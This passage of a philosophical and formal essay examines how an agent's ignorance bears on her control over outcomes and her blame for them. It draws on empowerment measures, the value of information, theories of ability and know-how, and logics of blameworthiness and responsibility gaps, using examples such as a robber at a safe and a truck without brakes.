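The calculation can also underrate an agent who is able to find out what she does not know. Most work uses the open-loop version, in which the agent fixes a whole sequence of acts in advance. Suppose the hidden bit is under a cover and she has two steps. "Lift the cover, then choose 0" gives either outcome half the time, and so does "lift the cover, then choose 1", so her open-loop empowerment over the outcome is 0. Letting her react to what she sees raises it to 1 bit, although Salge and colleagues expect such feedback to make little difference in most scenarios. Wang's plans have the same restriction, so an agent cannot look first and then decide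 what to type.

Empowerment includes only influence that the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any effect of this, directly or indirectly, it adds nothing to his empowerment. This restriction suits their purpose of giving an organism a quantity it could calculate from its own sensors. It is less suitable for a general account of control, because a woman who makes a will determines who gets her house even though she won't be alive to see it.

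### What a hint is worth

Success rates and bits don't measure how much the agent stands to gain or lose. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis from entropy to the wider class of convex costs. In the robber's case, ordinary arithmetic is enough to account for the gains and losses.

His two-code safe has the same structure as the hidden bit, except that he can also leave. Suppose an open safe is worth 1 to him, jail −2 and leaving 0. Guessing the code is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 on average, so he leaves. If a display shows him a code that is right 90% of the time, typing that code is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 on average, so he types it.

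The *value of information* is the expected worth of the best choice with the information, minus the expected worth of the best choice without it. For this display it is 0.7 − 0 = 0.7. The baseline is 0 because he would not have tried without the display. If someone had locked him in and forced him to type, the baseline would be −0.5 and the display would be worth 1.2.

| Display is right | Bits it carries | Worth of an attempt | Value of the information |
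|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| **60%** | 0.03 | −0.2 | 0 |
| **80%** | 0.28 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **90%** | 0.53 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **100%** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The display that is right 60% of the time carries information, but it has no value to him, because he would leave whatever it showed. An attempt breaks even when the display is right two thirds of the time, so the display changes what he does only if it is more accurate than that. A second display adds less value than the first. If it is also wrong 10% of the time, independently of the first, his best plan is to type the code when the two agree and leave when they don't. This plan is worth 0.81 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.79, which is only 0.09 more than the 0.70 he gets from the first display alone.

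Two sources of information can carry the same number of bits but differ in value. The display that is wrong 10% of the time carries 0.53 bits. A display that is never wrong but is blank 47% of the time also carries 0.53 bits on average, because it gives 1 bit when it works and none when it is blank. With this second display, the robber types the code if he can read it and leaves if he cannot.

| | Wrong 10% of the time | Blank 47% of the time |
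|---|---|---|
| **Bits** | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| **Value if jail costs 2** | 0.7 | 0.53 |
| **Value if jail costs 20** | 0 | 0.53 |

When penalties are mild, the agent should prefer the display that is sometimes wrong, because it lets him try every time. Once the jail penalty is greater than about 3.7, he should prefer the display that is sometimes blank.

### Good odds and guarantees

When the blank display shows a code, the robber knows how to open the safe. A display that is right 90% of the time never gives him that knowledge, and he should stop trying if the penalty of jail is greater than 9. The limit rises to 99 if the display is right 99% of the time and to 999 at 99.9%, but at any accuracy short of 100%, a large enough penalty should make him leave. Only a plan that succeeds in every state he considers possible is worth trying whatever the penalty. The yes-or-no answer of the logics therefore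 still matters once we have probabilities, because it is the answer for an agent who cannot accept any risk of failure.

Repetition also makes a failure more likely, even when each attempt has good odds. A robber who opens safes with the 90% display has about a 0.5% chance of opening fifty in a row, and on average he opens nine before he goes to jail.

A 90% success rate does not show whether the failures come from the agent's information or from the mechanism she acts through. If she knows the hidden bit perfectly but the mechanism reverses her choice at random 10% of the time, she still succeeds 90% of the time and transmits 0.53 bits, as she does with the faulty gauge. Replacing the faulty gauge with a perfect one would raise that to 1 bit, but no gauge showing the bit could help when the mechanism is at fault. Touchette and Lloyd call the first problem *sensor loss*, the uncertainty about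 the state that remains after observing it, and the second *control loss*, the uncertainty about the result that remains even when one knows both the state and the act. Somebody who wants to give the agent more control needs to know which of the two she suffers from, since training her will not correct a faulty mechanism.

### Bits about things nobody wants

The number of bits also does not reflect whether the outcomes an agent can choose between matter to the agent. A robber who knows nothing about the code has an empowerment of 1 bit at the safe because he can choose between leaving and typing, even though he cannot choose between an open safe and jail. An agent who knows the hidden bit also has an empowerment of 1 bit, and she can get the outcome she wants.

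The mismatch can be much larger. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot meant to keep a human powerful without knowing which of four goals she has. The robot can set up her surroundings in two ways, and she has three steps in which to act. In the first set-up she cannot reach any goal, but at each step she can flip one of seven switches unrelated to her goals, or none. That gives her eight options per step, so her empowerment is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. In the second set-up the switches do nothing, but she can reach whichever goal she likes. She can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or reach none, which makes 13 possible outcomes, so her empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore choose the first set-up,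 in which she cannot reach any goal.

In this example everybody can see the whole state, so her problem is not a lack of information. A second example is closer to the robber's. The human has two possible goals, and an interface gives her the one she pursues 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that anyone can recognise. Because an observer can tell when an attempt failed, her behaviour carries 0.9 bits about her goal, more than the 0.53 bits of the hidden-bit agent with the same success rate. If someone swaps the connections so that pursuing either goal delivers the other, her success rate falls from 90% to 0. The interface still carries 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can read her goal from the result.

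If she had known about the swap, she could have asked for the goal she did not want, as the robber does with an adviser who always lies. Capacity measures what someone who understands the channel could do with it. To measure what she can do, we have to treat the wiring as part of the hidden state. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of a swap, her context-free empowerment over the two goals is 0.

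Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that if someone can reach each of two separate goals with probability 0.9, the results must carry at least 0.53 bits of information about which one she was pursuing. For the agent with the faulty gauge, the results carry exactly this minimum. But results that carry this much information don't guarantee that she can reach her goals, as the swapped interface shows.

Even in 50,000 randomly generated situations where every outcome was one of the human's possible goals and nobody had swapped anything, the rank correlation between empowerment and a measure based on success rates averaged only 0.58. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures ranked the situations identically. The measure based on success rates has its own drawback, because someone must first list the goals the human might have. If her goal is missing from the list, her chance of reaching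 it does not affect the result.

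## Does control require knowing how?

A robber who cannot see a safe's code has no control over the safe if we average over the possible codes, but complete control if we consider only the actual code. Both calculations are correct, so arithmetic cannot settle which one measures control. Philosophers have mostly approached the question through the word "can", and one of their standard examples is also a safe.

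### Two senses of "can"

Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, describes a woman, Maisy, in front of a safe whose combination, 448-961-5237, she does not know. Nothing is wrong with her hands, so she can dial 448-961-5237, and dialling it opens the safe. Yet it sounds false to say that she can open the safe.

Schwarz concludes that "can" is ambiguous. Maisy can open the safe *effectively*, because something she can do would in fact open it, but she cannot open it *transparently*, which roughly means that she cannot open it simply by deciding to. Sometimes we mean only the effective sense, as when we say that Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds. Nobody thinks that he can choose to run exactly that time.

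Schwarz first defines the two abilities for someone with a choice to make. Her deliberation ends in a *volitional state*, such as an intention to dial a certain number. Other volitional states are *available* to her if she could reasonably have ended up in them instead. (A person with a severe fear of spiders may have no available intention to pick one up.) An act is *under her volitional control* if some available state would cause her to perform it. The definitions are then:

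- She can do something effectively if and only if some available volitional state would cause her to do it.
- She can do it transparently if and only if some available volitional state would cause her to do it, and she knows that this state would do so provided that the act is under her volitional control.

The proviso is meant for cases like Dotty's. She is in a room with one door, which is unlocked, but she believes it is locked. Intuitively, she can open it just by deciding to, although she thinks no decision of hers would work. She does know that if anything will open the door, trying it will. In a second case, the room has three doors, one of them unlocked, and an alarm that locks them all if she tries a wrong one. She believes all three are locked, and even if she learned that one was not, she would not know which to try. Schwarz holds that in this case she can leave only by luck.

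Transparent ability is less demanding than know-how, since the act need only work in those of the states she considers possible where some act does. In each of these cases, some act would in fact succeed:

| | Knows that some act works | Knows which act it is, if any works | Transparent ability | Know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maisy** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Dotty, one door** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
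| **Dotty, three doors** | No | No | No | No |
| **Maisy, once she learns the combination** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If Dotty controls whether she leaves the one-door room, control requires knowing what to do if anything can be done, but not know-how in the full sense.

Schwarz's first definitions do not cover a pianist on an Arctic expedition, who we may say can play the piano even though there is none for miles. His second version therefore uses *accessible* worlds, which are possible situations that hold fixed whichever facts matter in the conversation. In the effective sense, someone can do something if she does it in some accessible world, though Schwarz adds a ranking of worlds for cases that involve plans or obligations. In the transparent sense, she can do it if, in some accessible world, she does it because of a volitional state that warrants the belief that she will do it, with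 the same proviso as before.

The wording about warrant excludes an odd case. Suppose that as soon as Maisy forms an intention to dial the right number, a brain scanner signals to her that she is about to open the safe. It is then possible for her to open the safe knowingly, but she is no better at opening safes than before. In the stit formula on which an agent is able to do something if she could knowingly see to it, the knowledge must likewise exclude whatever she would learn only by forming the intention.

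In *Agentive Modals*, Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) handle such cases with a single definition, the *act-conditional analysis*. Someone can do a thing if and only if some act is practically available to her and, if she tried to do that act, she would do the thing. Their example, from Timothy Williamson, is Lizzie, who has one try at a grid of 100 buttons and does not know that the seventh wins a prize.

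If pushing the seventh button counted as available, Lizzie would be able to win, so Mandelkern and colleagues make availability depend on the goal. An act normally counts as available only if the agent could reasonably choose it with that goal in mind, which requires knowing that it is a way to reach or avoid the goal. When the goal is to win the prize, the only act available to Lizzie is "win the prize", and nothing determines which button she would push if she tried. They therefore consider it neither clearly true nor clearly false that she can win. When the goal is to push the seventh button, pushing it is available, and she can clearly do it.

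A bystander who knows the grid may still say that Lizzie can win, since she only has to push the seventh button. Mandelkern and colleagues allow for this by letting the relevant description of her situation vary. On a subjective reading, it includes only what she knows, and on an objective reading, it includes all the relevant facts. They also hold that ability entails know-how, but this know-how is easy to have on the objective reading. Given a description on which the seventh button wins, Lizzie knows that pushing it is a way to win. The knowledge condition therefore excludes people in her position only on the subjective reading.

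### What the stronger sense is for

Schwarz defends the importance of transparent ability through the word "ought". Suppose Maisy could prevent a tragedy by opening the safe, at no real cost to herself, and that nothing else she could do would be as good. One might then expect the following to hold:

1. If she knows that she can prevent the tragedy by opening the safe, she ought to open it.
2. She knows that she can open it effectively, because she knows that some number works and that she can dial any number.
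3. So, if the "can" in step 1 is the effective one, she ought to open the safe.

That conclusion seems wrong, so Schwarz holds that the candidates for what someone ought to do are the acts she can perform transparently. He argues that judgements about what people ought to do serve as advice. If you know the combination, you can reasonably advise Maisy to dial 448-961-5237, but not advise her to open the safe, because she would not know how to follow that advice. Schwarz rejects the alternative that she ought to open it but deserves no blame for failing, because such an "ought" could no longer guide anyone.

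The argument identifies the sense of "can" that is relevant to advice. Reaching a conclusion about control requires the further premise that people control only what others could sensibly ask of them. Even then, the conclusion depends on how the action is described, since one could sensibly ask Maisy to dial the number that opens the safe.

Mandelkern and colleagues say that the stronger sense also offers a kind of guarantee. In their example, Lizzie is on a plane that is losing height fast. One of the 100 buttons on the console turns on the autopilot, and the others ignite the fuel. The crew ask whether anyone can turn on the autopilot. If Lizzie says that she can, and the crew then find out that she does not know which button to press, they will rightly hold it against her. One of the buttons she could press would work, but the crew wanted someone they could rely on to turn on the autopilot.

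### Ability and know-how without control

In *Ability as Dependence Modality*, Santorio denies that ability has to involve control. A patient may be able to fight off a virus over the next few days, someone on a special medication may be able to process sugar very fast, and steel is able to withstand great pressure, but none of them controls the result.

Santorio's own condition is that the outcome must depend on the subject, meaning that facts about the subject, together with the laws of nature and certain background conditions, must determine whether the outcome occurs. He notes that this is much stronger than counterfactual dependence. If a beginner hits the target by chance, her hit depends counterfactually on her throw, but nothing about her determined that she would hit.

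Santorio also uses the condition against the act-conditional analysis. Ben, a mediocre darts player, is about to throw, and his friend Camille, a magician, will guide the dart to the target with a spell. If we judge Ben's throws with the spell in place, any throw he tries will hit, so by that analysis he is able to hit the target. But to Santorio it does not sound true that Ben is able to hit the target, because nothing Ben does makes any difference.

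Santorio, in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, considers someone with a ticket in a fair lottery and finds it as odd to say she is able to win as to say she is unable to. Maisy's case looks much the same if we take as background only that she wants to open the safe, because the facts about her don't settle which number she will dial. If the background includes her intention to dial 448-961-5237, they do settle it, and the safe opens. Dependence can therefore explain, without appealing to knowledge, why people hesitate over Maisy. But the explanation depends on which background we choose, and that choice raises the original question again.

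The virus and steel examples show that the word "able" is a poor guide to control. They are not evidence that anyone can control something without knowing how, because the patient does not control the virus.

Know-how can also survive the loss of control. Boylan (2024), in *Knowing How Is Knowing How You Are (or Could Have Been) Able*, discusses a version of Rachmaninov who has permanently injured a finger. He remembers how he used to play his Third Piano Concerto but can no longer manage some of the runs. In one sense he still knows how to play it, but in another he doesn't, since after months of practice with four fingers we could say that he had relearned it.

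Boylan explains this with a distinction that also applies to knowing where and knowing what. If every shop you know of is shut at midnight, you might say either that you don't know where to buy a newspaper or that you do know, but the shops are shut. The first statement is about what you can do as things are, which Boylan calls the *indicative* reading. The second is about what you could do if some of the facts were different, which he calls the *subjunctive* reading. On his definition, someone knows how to do A if there is some B such that she knows that she can do A by doing B. This "can" has both readings, and know-how entails ability only on the indicative one.

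On the subjunctive reading, we may set aside closing times, tiredness and injuries, but apparently not ignorance. In another of Boylan's examples, two hikers are too tired to jump a chasm on the only route that one of them remembers. They have heard of a shortcut through the forest but don't know where it is. The hiker who remembers the route can truly say that he knows where to go and that the trouble is the chasm, but he cannot truly say, on either reading, that he knows where to go to reach the forest path.

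So on either reading, Maisy does not know how to open the safe. If she knew the combination but had both arms in plaster, she would know how only on the subjunctive reading, and she would still have no control over the safe.

### Luck, knowledge and skill

If Maisy dials 448-961-5237 by chance, the safe opens, but it would be strange to say that she was in control. Such luck also counts against a simple and influential account of ability by the philosopher G. E. Moore (1912; not the Moore of the planning research). On his account, someone can do a thing if she would do it if she tried. Schwarz imagines that 448-961-5237 happens to be the first number Maisy would try. She would then open the safe if she tried, yet we still hesitate to say that she can open it.

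The argument shows that a lucky success is not an exercise of control, but not that only knowledge can remove the luck. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, takes ability to consist in success across a sufficient proportion of possible cases. This test concerns how often an agent succeeds, not what she knows, and Maisy still fails it, because a ten-digit combination has ten billion possibilities and she would dial a wrong number nearly every time.

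The two tests usually give the same result, because most people who can open a safe do so by knowing the combination. But suppose Maisy's grandmother once taught her the combination as a tune to tap out, and Maisy has forgotten the lesson. She thinks she is dialling at random, yet she dials 448-961-5237 whenever she sets out to open this safe. She has a reliable skill without knowing it. She passes a test based on success but fails Schwarz's, since nothing about her decision warrants the belief that the safe will open.

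Schwarz describes the reverse case. Betsy is a novice at darts, but a time traveller has told her that her next dart will hit the bullseye if she throws it. Schwarz argues that she can then hit the bullseye, even transparently, though she has no skill.

The safe opens whenever Maisy wants it to, which is a large part of what we mean by control. An accomplice who knew about the tune could rely on her, but she could not rely on herself. If a wrong number meant jail, she would have no good reason to touch the dial, whereas Betsy could sensibly bet her house on the next throw. Reliable skill without knowledge therefore gives a person control that somebody else can plan with, but that she can use only when she doesn't mind failing.

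Missing skill and missing information also need different remedies. Mandelkern and colleagues imagine Smith, an expert darts player who does not know that today's darts are heavier than usual. It sounds true to say that he is able to hit the bullseye and just has to compensate for the weight. Saying the same of a small child does not sound true. Smith only needs to be told about the weight, while the child needs years of practice.

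Another question is whether control requires knowledge or only a true belief. Schwarz's first definition requires knowledge and his second only a warranted belief. Suppose Maisy has a years-old note of the combination, and the owner has since changed the combination several times and happened to return to the same number. She doesn't know the combination, since the note is right only by coincidence. Yet she opens the safe on purpose, by the means she intended, and can do so again tomorrow if nobody changes the combination. Her luck is in how she came by her belief, which seems to matter much less to control than luck in what she dials. Schwarz's second definition therefore looks better for control.

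### Finding out at little cost

Schwarz uses an example to show that we do not always hold a person's ignorance fixed when we say what they can do. Someone making a video asks whether you can recite the first ten digits of π, and you answer, "Yes, what are they?" If a person can learn what they need to know in a moment, we talk as though they already had the ability.

The robber who can lift a cover and read the code is in a similar position, so control does not require already having the information. But the robber knows to start by lifting the cover, just as you know to start by asking for the digits. So if the argument is right, more people count as knowing how, but it does not show that anyone can have control without knowing how.

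Whether Maisy has control also depends on how hard it is to find out the combination. If a wrong number had no consequences, she could try all ten billion, but at five seconds each this would take her nearly 1,600 years, and nobody who needed the safe open would say that she could open it. If she has a locksmith's telephone number in her pocket, it makes sense to tell her to open the safe. There is no obvious place to draw a line between these cases. Anyone who draws one is deciding how much trouble a person can go to and still count as having had control from the start.

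The person must also realise that there is something to find out. Dotty, in the room with three doors, is sure that they are all locked. Even if a telephone on the wall would connect her to somebody who knew which one was open, she would have no reason to pick it up.

### The same act under another description

Charley can play the Moonlight Sonata but does not know that it is Eddie's favourite piece. Schwarz observes that "Charley can play Eddie's favourite piece" is true in one sense and false in another. The weaker sense, in which it is true, is not trivial, because few people can play the Moonlight Sonata. One might conclude that whether Charley controls an outcome depends on how we describe it, so that he controls whether he plays the Moonlight Sonata but not whether he plays Eddie's favourite piece.

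Whether we ordinarily say that someone can do something depends on how the action is described. In an example from Mandelkern and colleagues, Sally argues that Lizzie can push each of the buttons, and one of them is the winning button, so Lizzie can push the winning button and is therefore able to win. They think someone who had denied that Lizzie could win might reasonably retract the denial after hearing this. Schwarz reports that the longer he thinks about sentences like "Maisy can open the safe", the more inclined he is to call them true. He suggests that it is easier to lift a restriction on what we are talking about than to put it back.

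But Sally's speech doesn't change Lizzie's prospects, since Lizzie still has no idea which button to push. If control is a fact about Lizzie and not about the conversation, we have to settle on one description of the outcome before asking whether she controls it. The obvious choice is the description under which she wants the outcome. Lizzie wants the prize and has no special interest in the seventh button. This choice gives a clear answer for her, for Maisy and for the robber.

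It does not cover outcomes that an agent brings about without wanting them under any description. For example, whether Eddie hears his favourite piece tonight may depend entirely on Charley, who has never thought about it.

### A decisive act in ignorant hands

If Eddie wants to hear the piece, he only has to ask Charley for the Moonlight Sonata, so Charley's ability is as useful to him as it would be if Charley knew what Eddie liked. Similarly, if an engineer on the ground knows which button turns on the autopilot, Lizzie becomes the most important person on the plane. People who want someone in her position to do something may have to persuade, inform or deceive her, and people who want to stop her have a reason to keep her ignorant.

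Accounts of social power must decide whether to count people as powerful when they could change an outcome but don't know how. For example, a clerk's signature releases a large payment, but she believes that signing is a formality and that the money would go out anyway. One test of power is what her acts could bring about, and by this test she has power over the payment. Another is whether she would get what she wanted. She fails this test because, if she wanted to stop the payment, it would not occur to her to withhold her signature. A lobbyist listing people to approach should use the first test, or he will leave out the one person who can stop the payment. Someone predicting whose wishes will prevail should use the second.

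The argument shows that uninformed influence is worth something, and that a theory of power that ignored it would overlook people everyone else has to deal with. It does not show that this influence is a form of control, since people also have to deal with a locked door, which controls nothing. If the clerk signs whatever her manager puts in front of her, the manager steers the outcome, as does the adviser whom the robber always obeys.

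Unlike a door, Maisy could gain the know-how she lacks from a few words. If nobody else can reach the dial, she can also keep the safe shut, as the robber can, by leaving it alone. A thief who knows the combination but cannot reach the dial has to get past her refusal, perhaps by offering her a share of the contents. It would be easier not to mention the safe. He could tell her that dialling 448-961-5237 turns on the hall lights and ask her to do it for him. She could still refuse, but she would think she was only refusing to turn on the lights.

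## Blame when the agent did not know how to prevent the outcome

Suppose the thief's trick works. Maisy dials 448-961-5237 to turn on the hall lights, and he empties the safe. She could have prevented the theft by leaving the dial alone. According to the *principle of alternative possibilities*, a person is morally responsible for what she has done only if she could have done otherwise. Maisy therefore can't escape blame by saying that she had no choice. Harry Frankfurt gave the principle its usual wording in a 1969 paper that disputes it.

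Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, turn the principle into a definition. A group of agents is to blame for an outcome if two conditions hold:

- The outcome came about.
- The group had a strategy to prevent it.

This goes further than the principle, which can only show that someone is not responsible. A bank clerk who unlocks a vault at gunpoint could have refused, so she is to blame for the open vault under the definition, even though coercion is one of the excuses Frankfurt discusses.

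Their own example is a 2018 shooting in California in which a four-year-old boy accidentally killed his two-year-old cousin. The police arrested her grandfather on charges that included child endangerment. He did nothing that guaranteed her death, since a gun left within reach may harm nobody. But he could have prevented it by locking the gun away, so in the model he is to blame.

### The truck without brakes

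The definition gives doubtful verdicts when agents lack information. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, describe a self-driving truck that should stop at a junction to let a car pass, but its brakes have failed. The driver of the car sees the truck's flashing lights and sees that it is not slowing down. She understands that either speeding up or slowing down will save her, but she can't tell which, because it depends on the truck's exact speed:

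| | Car speeds up | Car slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **Truck is fast** | Collision | No collision |
| **Truck is slow** | No collision | Collision |

Suppose the truck is slow and she slows down. She could have prevented the collision by acting differently, so she is to blame under the plain definition. She would also have been to blame if she had sped up in front of a fast truck. Naumov and Tao doubt that a court would agree. The US Model Penal Code distinguishes guilty acts from guilty minds, and this driver does not have a guilty mind.

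They therefore strengthen the second condition to require that the group knew how to prevent the outcome, meaning that a single joint act would have worked from every initial state the group could not tell apart from the actual one. The driver did not know how, since speeding up fails in the top row and slowing down fails in the bottom row.

The truck also broadcasts its exact speed by radio. The driver does not receive the signal, but a self-driving car in her place would receive it and could work out that speeding up avoids a collision. If that car slows down, it is to blame, even though it did the same thing she did.

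Naumov and Tao write B_C φ for "group C is to blame for φ" and K_C φ for "C's pooled information showed beforehand that φ would be true". They give nine axioms and prove them complete. Three of them connect blame with knowledge:

- B_C φ → K_C (φ → B_C φ). A group that is to blame for something knew beforehand that it would be to blame if that thing happened.
- K_C (φ → ψ) → (B_C ψ → (φ → B_C φ)). Suppose that a group is to blame for ψ and knew that φ would bring ψ with it. If φ happened, the group is to blame for φ too.
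- If C cannot rule out being to blame for φ, D cannot rule out being to blame for ψ, and at least one of φ and ψ happens, then C and D together are to blame for "φ or ψ". This holds only if C and D have no members in common.

The driver example shows why the last axiom needs its proviso. She knew how to avoid "I slow down and we collide" by speeding up, and "I speed up and we collide" by slowing down. After a collision she is therefore to blame for one of these mishaps, but not for the collision itself, because she could not take both precautions at once, whereas two separate people could have.

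So her blame depends on how we describe what happened, just as Charley's control over Eddie's evening depends on how we describe the music. The sensible description is "there was a collision", because the collision is what matters to people.

Unlike the driver, Maisy is to blame under this definition. Leaving the dial alone keeps the safe shut in every state she considers possible, so she knew how to prevent it from opening. She did not know there was anything to prevent, but Naumov and Tao require an agent to know how to prevent an outcome, not to have any reason to expect it.

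### Blame as an expectation

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) base an agent's blame on what she thinks her act will do, but they first define a *degree of responsibility*. If an act is a cause of an outcome, its degree is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote was decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If he wins by 6 to 5, each of his voters has a degree of 1. An act that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

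An agent's *degree of blame* is her average degree of responsibility over the situations she considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely she thought each one was.

Suppose that ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets and the other nine hold blanks, and none of the marksmen knows who has the live ones. The man who has them bears a responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others bear 0. But each thinks there is a one in ten chance that his own bullets are live, so each has a degree of blame of

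1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10.

If a marksman notices that his rifle feels heavier and raises his estimate that he has the live bullets to 60%, his blame rises to 0.6, even if he is firing blanks. A marksman who is sure that somebody else has the live bullets has a blame of 0, even if he fires the fatal shot.

The same formula applies to the truck driver. If she thinks the truck is equally likely to be fast or slow and she slows down, her blame for a collision is 1/2. It would also have been 1/2 if she had sped up, so she could not have avoided it. If she is 70% sure that the truck is slow, her blame is 0.7 if she slows down and 0.3 if she speeds up. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out alternative acts and intentions, though they accept that moral judgements need both. One could account for the alternatives by subtracting the lowest blame she could have had. Her adjusted blame would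 then be 0 at even odds, and 0.4 if she slowed down when 70% sure that the truck was slow.

Maisy thought that the number only worked the lights, so her degree of blame for the open safe is 0. The two approaches therefore excuse different kinds of ignorance:

| | Expected harm | Knew how to prevent it | Naumov and Tao | Chockler and Halpern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Driver, at even odds** | Yes | No | Not to blame | 1/2 |
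| **Maisy** | No | Yes | To blame | 0 |
| **Self-driving car with the signal** | Yes | Yes | To blame | 1 |

It seems fairest to require both kinds of knowledge before blaming anyone fully, and neither definition does this.

Requiring a sure way to prevent harm for blame also excuses some careless people. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical adviser whose patient has a 60% chance of dying if untreated. Three treatments would lower this to 55%, 30% or 10%. None is certain to prevent his death, so an adviser who picks the worst one is not to blame by Naumov and Tao's definition.

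Gladyshev and colleagues suggest holding agents responsible for failing to choose the safest option. But a self-driving car on a motorway could always cut its tiny risk of an accident to zero by stopping in a car park, and we do not usually fault it for driving on. For such cases they suggest a milder test, under which agents are responsible only for increasing a risk. The adviser who picks the worst treatment is responsible under the first test but not the second, since she has lowered the risk from 60% to 55%. Under either test, an agent can be responsible even if no harm follows.

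### Groups in which nobody is to blame

Under Naumov and Tao's definition, no single marksman is to blame for the prisoner's death. Each could have held his fire, but this would have saved the prisoner only if his own bullets were the live ones. Only all ten marksmen together knew how to prevent the death, because the prisoner would have survived if none of them had fired.

Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues (2019) give a more complex example in *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information*, with a king and four community leaders. North has a pill containing 1 gram of poison, and East has one containing 3 grams. West's pill contains 3 grams of an antidote, and South's contains 5 grams. Four grams of either substance will kill the king, and a gram of one cancels a gram of the other. North and East have access to his wine first, then West and South, and nobody sees what the others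 do. All four drop in their pills, and the king dies from the 4 grams of antidote left over.

For Yazdanpanah and colleagues, a group is responsible if it could have avoided the outcome at some point in the history and no smaller part of it could have. No leader could have done so alone, but four groups could:

| Group | How it could have saved the king | Most that could be left in the cup |
|---|---|---|
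| **North and South** | Both keep their pills | 3 grams of either |
| **East and South** | Both keep their pills | 1 gram of poison or 3 of antidote |
| **West and South** | West drops his pill, South keeps his | 1 gram of poison or 3 of antidote |
| **North, East and West** | East drops his pill, the others keep theirs | 3 grams of poison or 2 of antidote |

North and West are not on the list. If they both keep their pills, East may keep his as well, and South's 5 grams of antidote will then kill the king.

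Yazdanpanah and colleagues describe responsibility as the ability to avoid an outcome given what one knows, but their formula is weaker. It requires only a uniform strategy that works from the group's actual state, which is the objective test of ability. "Always speed up" is uniform and works if the truck is slow, so by this formula the driver is responsible for the collision. The king's story does not show the difference, because West and South's plan works whatever the first two leaders did.

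Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) avoid the ambiguity in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* by defining two kinds of responsibility. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), the causal kind matches the ordinary test of whether the outcome would have happened without the group's actions. The driver has causal responsibility. The strategic kind also requires that the group knew it had the power to avoid the outcome, since people who lack relevant information can bring things about inadvertently.

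A decision has a *responsibility gap* when no single agent is responsible for its outcome. In their 2025 paper on such gaps, Naumov and Tao model a decision as a tree of points. The agents' actions at each point determine the next point, and every path ends in Yes or No. With perfect information, an agent is responsible for the outcome if, at some point on the path, she could have guaranteed the other outcome.

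The first example is the launch of American nuclear missiles. The President may authorise a launch, and two officers must then turn their keys at the same time. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, because each could have prevented the launch. Nobody is responsible if the missiles are not launched, because none of the three could have guaranteed a launch alone.

A *dictator* at a point is someone who can guarantee Yes from there and can also guarantee No. Naumov and Tao prove that a decision procedure with perfect information has no gaps if and only if every path passes through a point where somebody is a dictator. The dictator can be a different person on different paths. A dean who may either decide a question or pass it to a committee is a dictator at the start, so she is responsible for whatever the committee decides.

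It is easy to see that dictators prevent gaps, since a dictator could always have guaranteed the other outcome. The converse is more surprising, but the proof is short:

1. Suppose that a procedure has no gaps but has a path without a dictator. Somebody is responsible at the end of this path, so somebody on it could guarantee an outcome. Take the first point where this is so, and say that Ann can guarantee Yes there.
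2. Ann is not a dictator, so she cannot guarantee No. Nobody else can either, because Ann could thwart them.
3. Let Ann play to guarantee Yes. At each step, events can unfold in such a way that she still cannot guarantee No. If they do so to the end, the outcome is Yes, and nobody could have guaranteed No at any point from Ann's onwards.
4. As there are no gaps, somebody must be responsible for this Yes, so somebody could guarantee No at an earlier point. But Ann's point was the first at which anybody could guarantee anything.

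With imperfect information, Naumov and Tao count an agent as responsible for an outcome only if she knew how to guarantee a different one. Their definition of knowing how includes the extra clause for agents who foresee their own confusion. Suppose Alice holds out a long straw and a short one, and Bob picks one. Picking the other straw would have changed the result, but Bob did not know which straw was which, so he is not responsible for the result.

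The exact condition now splits into two bounds:

- If every path passes through a point where somebody knows how to guarantee Yes and also knows how to guarantee No, there are no gaps.
- If there are no gaps, every path passes through a point where somebody knows how to guarantee one outcome and has a strategy for the other, though she may not know what it is.

The second bound is weaker because step 2 of the proof requires that Ann be unable to guarantee No, not just that she not know how to do so.

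Neither statement is true in reverse. A version of the straws in which Bob may also concede is a counterexample to the reverse of the second. The robber who can leave the vault is in the same position, since he knows how to keep the safe shut but not which digit opens it. If he types the right digit, he is responsible for the open safe, because he could have left. If he types the wrong one, nobody is responsible for the safe staying shut.

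These theorems cover only decisions between two outcomes. Naumov and Tao describe a procedure with three outcomes, Yes, No and Maybe, in which one agent can always prevent any particular outcome. The procedure has no gaps, although nobody can ever guarantee an outcome.

### Ignorance that is the agent's own fault

Withholding information can create a gap in responsibility. If the marksmen had known who had the live bullets, he would have been responsible for the death. People can also keep themselves ignorant. Suppose the driver's car has a radio that receives distress signals, but she switched it off that morning because the chatter annoyed her. At the junction she knows no more than before, and she again slows down in front of a slow truck.

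Philosophers disagree about whether her ignorance still excuses her. On a strict view, people are to blame only for what they do knowingly, so she is at most to blame for switching off the radio. Someone who did the same and never met a truck would be equally to blame.

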